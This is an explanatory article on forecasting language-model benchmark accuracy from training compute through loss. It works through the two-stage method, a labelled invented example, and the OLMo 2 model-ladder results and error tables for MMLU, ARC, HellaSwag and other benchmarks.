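# Which benchmarks can be forecast from compute through loss to accuracy

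## How a benchmark score is forecast from compute and loss

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers produce it mainly by pretraining, which means running it over a very large body of text and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one). Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so it falls as the predictions improve. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training, counted in FLOPs, and is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's accuracy is the share it gets right.

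Benchmark forecasting means estimating that accuracy before anyone has trained the model. It is useful mainly because training is expensive. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, estimates that training xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 cost $490 million. Experiments cost even more in total. Of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, Epoch AI attributes only about $500 million to the final training runs of released models. Developers use cheap runs to choose the training text, the architecture and the length of training, but those runs are useful only if their results also hold for a model hundreds of times more expensive. Forecasts could also help safety teams anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous capabilities, as van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hinted Scaling Laws*.

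Loss on general text falls along a smooth curve as training scale increases, and developers can extrapolate that curve. But a lower loss does not reliably bring a better score on a given benchmark. Developers therefore usually forecast in two stages, first predicting a loss from training scale and then predicting accuracy from that loss. A direct forecast skips the loss and fits a curve from training scale to accuracy. Both methods use results from small models to forecast the accuracy of a larger one.

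### The benchmarks and their two answer formats

Most of this research uses the same few benchmarks. The option and question counts below come from *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for running such tests. The chance level is the score expected from random guessing.

| Benchmark | What it asks | Options | Chance level | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4 | 25% | 14,042 |
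| HellaSwag | The likeliest continuation of an everyday scene | 4 | 25% | 10,042 |
| ARC-Easy | Grade-school science | 4 | 25% | 2,376 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder grade-school science | 4 | 25% | 1,172 |
| PIQA | Which of two methods achieves a practical goal | 2 | 50% | 1,838 |
| Social IQa | People's motives and reactions in social situations | 3 | 33% | 1,954 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday general knowledge | 5 | 20% | 1,221 |
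| OpenBookQA | Elementary science facts applied to new cases | 4 | 25% | 500 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a short passage | 2 | 50% | 3,270 |

GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, has no answer options. The model writes out a solution and is scored only on whether the final number is correct, so guessing scores almost zero.

An ARC-Easy question about what mainly makes up the Earth's core has the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. In ranked classification, the tester puts each option after the question in a separate prompt and records the probability the model gives it. The most probable option counts as the answer. Longer answers are less probable simply because they have more tokens, so testers usually correct for length. In lettered multiple choice, the prompt lists all four options, marked A to D, and the model's answer is the letter it gives the highest probability.

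Small models can rarely use the answer letters. Gu and colleagues followed OLMo-7B-0424, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through its training. Its score on lettered MMLU stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, while ranked classification gave a useful signal from early on. They also compared fifteen finished models on ARC-Challenge. The weakest eight scored near chance with letters and above it with ranked classification. Strong models do better with letters. Llama 3 70B, a large model from Meta, scored 93.7% with them and 69.0% without. This complicates forecasting, because the format that gives a usable curve for small models is often not the one developers use for the scores they publish for large models.

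### Stage one: from training scale to loss

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used the two-stage method to forecast eight benchmarks for the open OLMo 2 models, and their formulas are typical. The first is

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the part of the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows, at a rate set by α. Similarly, B/D^β is the part that comes from the limited amount of training text, and it shrinks as D grows, at a rate set by β. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The forecaster trains the small models, measures their losses, and looks for the values of A, α, B, β and E that best fit the measurements.

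The formula comes from earlier work on general text loss. Bhagia and colleagues assume that it also holds for task loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to a benchmark's correct answers. Task loss is measured in bits per byte of answer text. If a model assigns the four-byte answer "iron" a probability of 1 in 16, the loss is four bits over four bytes, or 1 bit per byte. At a probability of 1 in 4, it drops to 0.5. Other forecasters use validation loss, the average loss on general held-out text such as C4, a large collection of web pages. They can use the same validation loss for every benchmark, whereas task loss needs a separate curve for each.

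### Stage two: from loss to accuracy

The second formula is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

Acc(L) = a/(1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))) + b

L₀ is the loss at the middle of the S, where the curve is steepest, and k sets how steep it is there. With k positive, the fraction without its a rises from 0 to 1 as the loss rises. Accuracy falls as the loss rises, so a is negative, b is the ceiling, and a + b is the floor. For HellaSwag, Bhagia and colleagues obtained a = −0.73 and b = 0.99, which puts the floor at 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The match is looser for Social IQa, where their fit has a floor of 40% and guessing would score 33%.

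The curve is flat at both ends because a slightly higher probability for the right answer seldom changes which option ranks first. A very weak model gives the right answer too little advantage over the wrong ones for a small gain to matter, so accuracy stays near chance. A very strong model already ranks the right answer first on nearly every question. In between, many questions are close to a tie, so a small gain moves the right answer into first place on many of them at once.

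Small models mostly fall on the lower part of this curve, which leaves less data for the upper part. Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to steady the fit, so their ceilings near 100% are partly assumed. But benchmarks contain mislabelled questions, which may keep even an excellent model below 100%.

A deeper objection is that the version starting from validation loss relies on two assumptions, which *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies. It assumes that the average loss contains all the information needed to predict every task, and that a sigmoid describes the relation between loss and accuracy well. Using task loss reduces the reliance on the first assumption but doesn't remove it. Task loss covers only the correct answers, while accuracy in ranked classification also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong ones. Two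 models could give "iron" the same probability but differ on whether "magma" gets a higher one. The sigmoid works only to the extent that the probabilities of right and wrong answers change together in a regular way as models improve.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has fitted both stages for a four-option benchmark. Stage one gave A = 200, B = 1,000, E = 0.5 and both exponents equal to one third, so each term needs only a cube root. Stage two gave a = −0.75, b = 1, k = 8 and L₀ = 0.70. Real exponents vary a lot. Bhagia and colleagues found 0.23 and 0.24 for MMLU, but 0.79 and 0.20 for ARC-Challenge.

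The target model will have 8 billion parameters and train on 1 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion = 4.8 × 10²² FLOPs. The cube roots of the parameter and token counts are 2,000 and 10,000, so the forecast loss is 200/2,000 + 1,000/10,000 + 0.5 = 0.70. This loss equals L₀, so the fraction is half of a, or 0.375, and the forecast accuracy is 1 − 0.375 = 62.5%. The table compares this forecast with the largest small model in the fit and a third model with the same compute as the target.

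| Invented model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest small model | 1 billion | 64 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 | 34% |
| Target model | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² | 0.70 | 62.5% |
| Smaller model, longer training | 1 billion | 8 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² | 0.75 | 55% |

The target uses 125 times the compute of the largest small model, and this ratio is the extrapolation distance. The last row shows why many forecasters enter parameters and tokens separately. Two models trained with the same compute can score seven points apart, but a formula with compute as its only input would predict the same score for both. The loss also stays above E, which is 0.5 here, however much compute the developer uses, so the accuracy this sigmoid predicts stays below 87%.

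Now let stage one be slightly off, with a forecast loss of 0.72 where the true value is 0.70. For small misses,

accuracy error ≈ slope of the sigmoid × loss error

and in the middle of the S the slope is a × k/4, here −1.5. A loss 0.02 too high therefore makes the forecast accuracy 0.03, or 3 points, too low. Near the floor the same miss hardly matters: at a loss of 1.2 it costs about 0.2 points. Real benchmarks differ just as much. On the curves that Bhagia and colleagues fitted, a loss error of 0.01 at the steepest point costs about 2.3 points on HellaSwag and 0.5 on CommonsenseQA. HellaSwag needs a far more exact loss forecast for the same accuracy.

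### Measuring the miss

Absolute error is the gap between forecast and actual accuracy, in percentage points. Relative error is that gap as a percentage of the actual accuracy. In the example, the forecast is 59.5% and the actual accuracy is 62.5%, so the absolute error is 3 points and the relative error is 4.8%.

The choice between absolute and relative error can change which benchmark looks hard to forecast. Forecasts in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, missed by an average of 1.5 percentage points on both PIQA and LBPP, a set of programming problems. The relative error was 1.9% on PIQA but 13.4% on LBPP, because the large models got around 81% of PIQA right and only about 11% of LBPP.

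Relative error also makes forecasts look more accurate on tests where random guessing scores well. Guessing gets 50% on PIQA, and those points increase the accuracy figure that the error is divided by. Before fitting their curves, Krajewski and colleagues subtract the chance level from accuracy and divide by the distance from chance to 100%. On that scale, 81% on PIQA becomes 62%, and a miss of 1.5 points becomes 3 points.

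Chained error is the error of the whole two-stage forecast. To test stage two alone, a researcher can feed the target model's actual loss into the sigmoid and compare the predicted accuracy with the actual accuracy. The two stages' errors may add up or cancel, so the chained error can be small even when both stages are poor. If stage one makes the invented forecast 3 points too low, the chained error is about 1 point when the sigmoid runs 2 points too high, but about 5 when it runs 2 points too low.

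### Two senses of "predictable"

Researchers call a benchmark predictable either because the measured points lie close to a simple curve or because a forecast for a larger, unseen model turned out to be right. Van Adrichem and colleagues distinguish these as fit error and extrapolation error, but much of the literature uses one word for both.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, find predictable scaling on only 18 of 46 tasks. They use "predictable" in the first sense, meaning that existing results closely follow a simple trend. The second sense requires testing the forecast on a model that was left out of the fit. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) contains such a test. A two-stage forecast put a held-out model at 0.3837 on CORE, an average over 22 tasks, and the model scored 0.3865. The forecast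 was close, but errors on single tasks can offset one another in an average.

A good fit does not guarantee a good forecast. On ARC-Challenge, Krajewski and colleagues found that a two-stage sigmoid fit the data more closely than one of their direct curves but extrapolated worse. Averaged over all the benchmarks, however, the direct curves also had the better fit. Their comparison of two direct curves is stronger evidence. On the data used for fitting, a flexible curve with six adjustable numbers had a typical error of 0.7 points, against 1.1 for a plain curve with two. On larger models, the flexible curve missed by an average of 2.0 points and the plain curve by 1.5. The difference is small, but it is what we would expect if the extra flexibility went into matching noise.

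A correct forecast can also mislead, since most studies test only one or two target models. Errors in the compute-to-loss and loss-to-accuracy stages may cancel out. On a benchmark as short as OpenBookQA, where each question is worth 0.2 points, ten more right or wrong answers also shift the score by two points.

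## Eight benchmarks forecast for the OLMo 2 models

The Allen Institute for AI releases its OLMo models with their training text, code and intermediate versions. Bhagia and colleagues, most of whom work at the institute, used models trained with much less compute to forecast how two OLMo 2 models would score on eight benchmarks, then compared the forecasts with the real scores. One OLMo 2 model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other has 13 billion and was trained on 5 trillion. They published the results in December 2024 and later revised them. The forecast errors below are from the first version.

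### The sixteen small models

The small models had 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Bhagia and colleagues trained each size for four lengths. The shortest was 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of compute, and the others were two, five and ten times as long. Training all sixteen models took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, which is 3.2% of the compute used to train the 7B target and slightly under 1% of the compute used to train both targets.

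The largest small model used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The 7B target used roughly 80 times as much compute, and the 13B target roughly 200 times as much. The targets also trained on many more tokens per parameter. The 7B model had about 570, while no small model had more than 200. The forecast therefore applies the loss formula at higher token-to-parameter ratios than any of the models used to fit it.

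The training schedules also had to match. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the parameters, and developers lower it as training goes on, which has a large effect on the finished model. Each small model completed this decline, but the 7B run had stopped partway through it, at 3.9 trillion tokens. Bhagia and colleagues therefore trained the 7B model on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the rate, so that the unfinished run would not add to the gap between forecast and score. Both target models predate OLMo 2's final training stage on specially selected text, so their scores are not those of the released models.

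Stage one fitted the five numbers in the loss formula to sixteen losses per benchmark, one from each small model. Stage two had far more data because each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) also has a loss and an accuracy. Each fit of the sigmoid's four numbers used about 1,400 checkpoints. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run are almost the same model, so these points contain much less information than 1,400 separately trained models would.

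Using even less compute to train the small models made most forecasts worse. With only the small models that took the least compute, 0.1% of the 7B target's, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding small models of a larger size helped more than training the existing sizes for longer.

### Four close forecasts and four poor ones

All scores in the table are percentages from ranked classification, with five worked examples before each question. The scores for the largest small model are approximate readings from plots.

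| Benchmark | Largest small model | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 7B absolute error | 13B forecast | 13B actual | 13B absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 36 | 48.4 | 49.0 | 0.6 | 51.3 | 51.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 64 | 82.5 | 81.3 | 1.2 | 85.3 | 83.2 | 2.1 |
| PIQA | 75 | 81.2 | 82.0 | 0.8 | 82.1 | 83.0 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 52 | 58.7 | 59.9 | 1.2 | 59.9 | 61.6 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 64 | 75.7 | 72.6 | 3.1 | 77.6 | 74.1 | 3.5 |
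| OpenBookQA | 38 | 44.2 | 49.4 | 5.2 | 44.9 | 48.6 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 70 | 76.6 | 84.6 | 8.0 | 77.2 | 87.2 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 40 | 51.5 | 61.9 | 10.4 | 52.7 | 63.8 | 11.1 |
| Average | | | | 3.8 | | | 4.2 |

Almost none of the benchmarks has an error close to the average. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge account for about 60% of the total error on each target, and without them the average error is 2.0 points for both. Six of the eight forecasts were too low for both targets, and only those for HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA were too high.

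Forecast errors are easier to interpret when compared with the improvement being forecast. PIQA and HellaSwag have similar errors on the 7B model, at 0.8 and 1.2 points, but PIQA rose by only about 7 points from the largest small model, while HellaSwag rose by 17. The HellaSwag forecast is therefore more impressive, because its error is a smaller share of the improvement. On ARC-Challenge, the forecast captured roughly half of a rise of about 22 points. ARC-Easy was slightly worse, with about 6 points forecast out of 14.

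The forecast error on OpenBookQA falls from 5.2 points for the 7B model to 3.7 for the 13B, but this is not evidence that the benchmark is easier to forecast at the larger scale. The forecasts were too low for both models and predicted a rise from 7B to 13B. The 13B model instead scored 0.8 points lower than the 7B, a difference of four questions out of 500, which brought its score closer to the forecast.

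Bhagia and colleagues left BoolQ and Winogrande out of the main eight benchmarks because the small models' scores on both fluctuated instead of rising steadily with scale. (Winogrande asks which of two candidates fits a blank in a sentence, so guessing scores 50%.) The average errors therefore cover only benchmarks that passed this basic check, though it used only the small models and could be made before training a target model.

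### Errors from the loss and errors from the curve

To see which stage failed, Bhagia and colleagues also fed each target's actual loss into the fitted sigmoid. For ARC-Challenge on the 7B model, this gave an accuracy of about 57.2%, which is 4.7 points (7.6%) below the real 61.9%. The full forecast was 51.5% because the predicted loss was 7.0% too high, which added another 5.7 points of error.

The same subtraction works for every benchmark. In the table below, a minus sign means that the stage pushed the forecast too low. Bhagia and colleagues state the direction of the curve's error for four benchmarks, and it follows from their fitted formulas for the other four. The published parameters and percentages are rounded, so the split is approximate.

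| Benchmark | 7B: relative error in loss | 7B: points from loss | 7B: points from curve | 13B: relative error in loss | 13B: points from loss | 13B: points from curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | −0.7 | +0.1 | 0.2% | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | +0.3 | +0.9 | 1.2% | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| PIQA | 2.0% | +1.1 | −1.9 | 2.7% | +1.3 | −2.2 |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | −4.0 | +2.8 | 3.6% | −3.5 | +1.8 |
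| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | +3.8 | −0.7 | 18.5% | +5.9 | −2.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | −1.1 | −4.1 | 0.9% | −0.8 | −2.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | −4.2 | −3.8 | 16.0% | −4.8 | −5.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | −5.7 | −4.7 | 9.4% | −7.6 | −3.5 |

On the 7B model, the two stages contributed similar error on average, 2.6 points from the loss forecast and 2.4 from the curve from loss to accuracy, but the source of the error varies by benchmark. OpenBookQA had one of the best loss forecasts of the eight, and nearly all of its error comes from a curve that rises too slowly. On the 7B model, CommonsenseQA had a good curve but a loss forecast that was far too low. On ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, both stages erred in the same direction.

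The size of the loss error is a poor guide to the resulting error in accuracy, because the curves differ in steepness. The loss forecast was off by almost twice as much on ARC-Easy as on ARC-Challenge, yet the error moved the accuracy forecast by fewer points. Around the 7B model's score, a 1% error in the loss moves the accuracy forecast by about 0.3 points on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Easy, and by nearly a full point on HellaSwag and Social IQa. HellaSwag's accuracy forecast was good because its loss forecast was extremely accurate. If its loss forecast had been 11.7% too low, as CommonsenseQA's was, its accuracy forecast would have risen by roughly 8 to 10 points, compared with about 4 on CommonsenseQA.

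### Where the loss forecasts went wrong

The fitted formulas may explain the trouble on ARC-Easy. The fit put E, the floor in the loss formula, at 0.56 bits per byte. The published forecasts and errors imply that the actual losses were below this floor, at about 0.53 for the 7B model and 0.51 for the 13B model. At a loss of 0.56, the fitted sigmoid gives an accuracy of about 79%. No amount of compute could have produced a higher forecast, but the 7B model scored 84.6%.

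On CommonsenseQA the fit went to the opposite extreme, setting the floor E to 0.00, the lowest value Bhagia and colleagues allowed. With no floor, the forecast loss fell too far for both targets. Sixteen small models probably can't determine where the true floor lies, because their losses are all some distance above it. A slightly different floor, offset by slightly different exponents, would fit the small models about equally well but give a different loss at 80 or 200 times the compute.

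The quality of the fit did not show which forecasts would be accurate. On the small models, the loss formula had an average relative error of 0.48% for ARC-Challenge and 0.46% for MMLU, but its loss forecast for the 13B target missed by 9.4% on ARC-Challenge and 0.2% on MMLU. The sigmoids for HellaSwag and ARC-Easy both fitted the checkpoints with an error of 1.10%, but given the 7B model's actual loss, one missed the accuracy by 1.1% and the other by 4.5%. The points for all eight benchmarks lie close to a simple curve, but the forecasts were accurate for only about half of them.

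A different input to the loss formula gives an even clearer case. Bhagia and colleagues refitted stage one with total compute in place of separate parameter and token counts, using

L(C) = A/C^α + E

where C is the compute. This formula has three numbers to fit instead of five, and it fitted the small models less closely on every benchmark. The table shows what happened to the loss forecasts for the 7B target.

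| Benchmark | Relative error in loss, from parameters and tokens | Relative error in loss, from compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 5.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 2.4% |

On the two ARC benchmarks, the formula with the worse fit gave much better forecasts. The ARC errors are therefore partly due to the formula, though compute isn't a better input in general, since using it tripled the error on MMLU. The original forecasts don't show that ARC-Challenge is unpredictable, particularly as forecasts that start from validation loss are much more accurate on it.

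Bhagia and colleagues also tried skipping the loss, but this did not reliably reduce the errors. They merged the two formulas into one with seven adjustable numbers that predicts accuracy directly from parameters and tokens. For the 7B model, the relative error on MMLU was 5.6%, compared with 1.3% for the two-stage forecast, and on ARC-Challenge it rose from 16.9% to 21.7%. On HellaSwag it fell from 1.4% to 0.5%. On CommonsenseQA the fit was so poor that the forecast no longer depended on the number of parameters. One disadvantage of the merged formula is that it can be fitted only to the sixteen finished models, because the 1,400 checkpoints help only when there is a separate curve from loss to accuracy.

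### When two errors cancel

Four of the eight benchmarks look well forecast, but two of them partly by luck, because their errors offset each other. On Social IQa, the loss forecast for the 7B model was too high, which should have made the accuracy forecast 4.0 points too low. But the curve from loss to accuracy overestimated accuracy by 2.8 points, so the chained error was only 1.2 points. On PIQA, the loss forecast was too low and the curve underestimated accuracy by 1.9 points, which left a chained error of 0.8 points.

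There is a simple test for this that needs no fitted parameters. If the chained error is smaller than the error of the curve alone, the loss error must have pulled the forecast in the opposite direction. The two excluded benchmarks both meet this test on the 7B model:

| Benchmark | Relative error in loss | Relative error of the curve alone | Relative chained error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
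| Winogrande | 4.5% | 23.7% | 8.9% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |

BoolQ's chained error puts it among the benchmarks that were forecast well. Its error is lower than Social IQa's and less than half a percentage point higher than HellaSwag's. But its loss forecast was about as bad as CommonsenseQA's, and Bhagia and colleagues had set it aside because the small models' scores were so erratic.

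Cancellation also lowers the average miss, which was 3.8 points on the 7B model and 4.2 on the 13B but would have been about 5.0 and 5.5 if the two stages' errors had always added up. MMLU and HellaSwag are the only benchmarks of the eight where both stages were accurate on both targets, and on HellaSwag the two small errors added up. Accuracy in both stages is a better reason to trust a forecast than a small chained error, because two opposite errors may not stay the same size as models grow. On Social IQa, the curve's error shrank by a full point from the 7B target to the 13B while the loss error's effect shrank by only half a point, so the chained error grew.

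### Why one close hit is weak evidence

Even without cancellation, a poor method sometimes gives an accurate forecast. Suppose that forecast errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point for a predictable benchmark and 5 points for an unpredictable one. A forecast will then be within 1 point of the truth 68% of the time for the predictable benchmark and 16% of the time for the unpredictable one. If the two sorts of benchmark are equally common, nearly one in five of these close forecasts is for an unpredictable benchmark. A miss of 10 points is far more informative, because it is ten standard deviations for the predictable benchmark but only two for the unpredictable one. The ARC errors are therefore stronger evidence about these particular forecasts than the good result on MMLU.

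The second target adds limited evidence because both forecasts come from the same small models and fitted curves, and the 13B model used only about 2.4 times the compute of the 7B. An error at one target will usually recur at the other, and so will errors that cancel by chance.

A partial repeat of the experiment in *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) is more useful. It forecasts the same 13B model from 25 small models, using the same two formulas, but adds a fifth size of 3.2 billion parameters and a shorter training length. The larger size cuts the extrapolation distance from about 200 to about 32. The two research teams overlap.

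| Benchmark | 13B absolute error, Bhagia and colleagues | 13B absolute error, Heineman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 10.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 11.1 | 8.4 |

The average error fell from 4.2 points to 2.7, as one would expect with a shorter extrapolation. But MMLU went from the best forecast of the eight to the fifth best, and HellaSwag went from fourth to first. The new size doesn't explain the change on MMLU either, since Heineman and colleagues had a relative error of 4.3% on it, or about 2.2 points, using only models of about 1 billion parameters or fewer, while the original forecast from a very similar set had missed by 0.7%. Details of the fit presumably account for the difference. An error of 1.7 or 2.2 points is still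 good, but the method can't be relied on to match the original 0.3. Heineman and colleagues suggest that an error smaller than the target's fluctuation from checkpoint to checkpoint is possible only by chance.

The original and repeat results for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA aren't directly comparable, because the scoring of both benchmarks evidently changed, perhaps in how it corrects for answer length. The published errors imply that the 13B model scored about 65% on OpenBookQA in the repeat, against 48.6% in the original, and about 79% on CommonsenseQA, against 74.1%. The repeat's CommonsenseQA forecast is also another that got the score nearly right from an inaccurate loss, with errors of 0.6 points in the score and 8.75% in the loss.

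The large forecast errors recurred more consistently than the small ones. ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy had the two least accurate forecasts of the eight in both studies. In the repeat, the forecast for Winogrande, which the original study had excluded, was off by 10.0 points. The BoolQ forecast, which had been very close for the 7B model, was off by 4.1 points.

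## The same benchmarks with another loss, format or model size

In the OLMo 2 forecasts, ARC-Challenge looks hard to predict and MMLU looks easy. These forecasts all use task loss to link the two stages, ranked classification as the answer format, and sixteen small models to predict targets with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Bhagia and colleagues tried alternatives to each of these choices, and some completely change the order of which benchmarks are easy or hard to predict.

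### Three losses, three rankings

The forecasts were repeated with two other losses, validation loss on C4 and task cross-entropy. Task cross-entropy takes the wrong options into account as well as the right one. The table gives absolute errors in percentage points. Its averages are calculated from its rows because the published averages don't match the published rows.

| Benchmark | 7B: task loss | 7B: C4 loss | 7B: task cross-entropy | 13B: task loss | 13B: C4 loss | 13B: task cross-entropy |
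|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 1.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 10.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 8.7 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 0.9 | 13.1 | 11.1 | 2.5 | 12.3 |
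| Average | 3.8 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 5.3 |

With C4 loss, the 7B error on ARC-Challenge falls from 10.4 points to 0.9, so its forecast moves from the worst of the eight to the second best. The error on ARC-Easy falls from 8.0 points to 1.0, but the errors on HellaSwag and Social IQa both rise from 1.2 points to 3.7. With task cross-entropy, the MMLU error rises from 0.6 points to 9.0, while Social IQa has the best forecast.

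The order of the benchmarks under task loss barely predicts their order under either of the other losses. On the 7B model, the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, is about −0.2 with C4 loss and 0.2 with task cross-entropy. Only PIQA, which had just a small rise to forecast, stays within 2.5 points for every loss and both targets.

Bhagia and colleagues conclude that C4 loss gives higher errors overall, and they lean towards task loss as a general rule. However, C4 loss has the lower average error, though only because of the two ARC benchmarks. Over the other six, the average error with task loss is 2.0 points on both targets, while with C4 loss it is 2.4 points on one and 3.9 on the other. Bhagia and colleagues also give more weight to MMLU and HellaSwag, where task loss does best, because chance affects the score less on a test with over 10,000 questions.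 That is a fair reason to discount OpenBookQA, but not ARC. On ARC-Challenge, which has 1,172 questions, the sampling error of an accuracy near 62% is about 1.4 points, far too small to explain the difference between a 10.4-point error and a 0.9-point one.

C4 loss has its own weakness because all eight forecasts depend on a single stage-one formula. The formula underestimated the C4 loss by 2.0% for the 7B model and 3.8% for the 13B, which raised every accuracy forecast. The accuracy errors were larger for the 13B model than for the 7B on all eight benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, the error rose from 1.0 point to 5.1. Bhagia and colleagues attribute the close 7B forecast on that benchmark to randomness, because the curve had fitted the small models' scores poorly.

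It is unclear why C4 loss suits ARC. Bhagia and colleagues suggest that C4's web pages may overlap in subject matter with some benchmarks, and they warn that the advantage may not extend to tests from other domains. Later evidence on validation loss is mixed. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plots accuracy against validation loss for models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, some trained on repeated text and some on paraphrases. On every task, the models closely follow a single curve, but the paper doesn't use it to forecast the accuracy of a larger model.

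Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, extrapolated within a single training run of OLMo 3 7B, a later model in the OLMo series. They fitted a curve from validation loss to accuracy over the first 80,000 training steps and compared its prediction with the score at step 1.4 million. The prediction was off by 13.1 points on ARC-Challenge and 0.1 on ARC-Easy. The test differs from the OLMo 2 one in that it used an exponential curve and measured loss on FineWeb, another web collection. Still, it shows that validation loss doesn't always predict ARC accuracy, and that a forecast can be accurate on one ARC benchmark but not the other.

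### Why counting the wrong options made MMLU worse

Since ranked accuracy also depends on the wrong options, a loss that includes them ought to be the better guide. Task cross-entropy is

TaskCE = average over questions of [L_right + ln(Σ exp(−L_k))]

L_right is the model's loss on the right option, and the sum runs over the losses L_k of all the options. The bracket is zero if the model gives all its weight to the right option. If two options tie, it is ln 2, or 0.69.

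Task cross-entropy did improve the second stage, which predicts accuracy from loss. When Bhagia and colleagues used the target models' actual losses, the average relative error in accuracy was 2.75% with task cross-entropy and 3.6% with task loss. But task cross-entropy changes little as models improve. For example, if the right option of a two-option question has a loss of 0.9 and the wrong one has a loss of 1.0, the model picks the right option, but the cross-entropy is 0.64, only 0.05 lower than if the two losses were equal.

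On PIQA, accuracy rises from chance (50%) to 83% as task cross-entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.65, or about 8 percentage points for every 0.01 of loss. The loss forecast for the 13B model was off by 0.6%, or about 0.004, which corresponds to roughly 3 points of accuracy. On that model, the loss-to-accuracy curve alone had a relative error of 0.9%, and the full forecast from compute to accuracy had a relative error of 2.9%.

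On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the loss forecasts missed by between 4% and 5%, which is respectable for task loss but contributed to accuracy errors of 9 to 13 points. Bhagia and colleagues noticed that the fitted formula underestimated small models with short training and overestimated those with long training. If that pattern continues, the errors will be largest for the targets, which trained on many more tokens per parameter than any small model. HellaSwag had a different problem, because all its small-model points lay on the straight part of the curve and gave no indication of where it bends towards 100%.

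The smallest error in the comparison, 0.1 points on OpenBookQA for the 13B model, is equivalent to half a question out of 500. Assuming the forecast rises with scale, the published errors imply that it was about 45.9% for the 7B model, which scored 49.4%, and about 48.6% for the 13B model, which scored 48.6%. The close match at 13B is therefore a coincidence, because the forecast rose by almost 3 points between the two models while the actual score fell by 0.8.

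### Lettered answers

All these forecasts are for ranked classification, but *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the finished models, uses only lettered multiple choice for MMLU. Format also affects how hard a benchmark looks. According to *In Case You Missed It* (2024), ARC-Challenge seems much harder than ARC-Easy mainly because testers score each option separately. Letting the model see all the options can raise accuracy by up to 35% and shrink the gap between the two up to sixfold.

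Bhagia and colleagues tracked lettered accuracy through the training of both target models and found three phases. Accuracy stays at chance at first, then climbs rapidly, then grows slowly and steadily for the rest of the run. The rapid climb comes at the same point on every benchmark, around step 70,000 for the 7B model and step 20,000 for the 13B. The model is probably learning to match letters to options at that point, since it is unlikely to learn about science and social situations at the same time.

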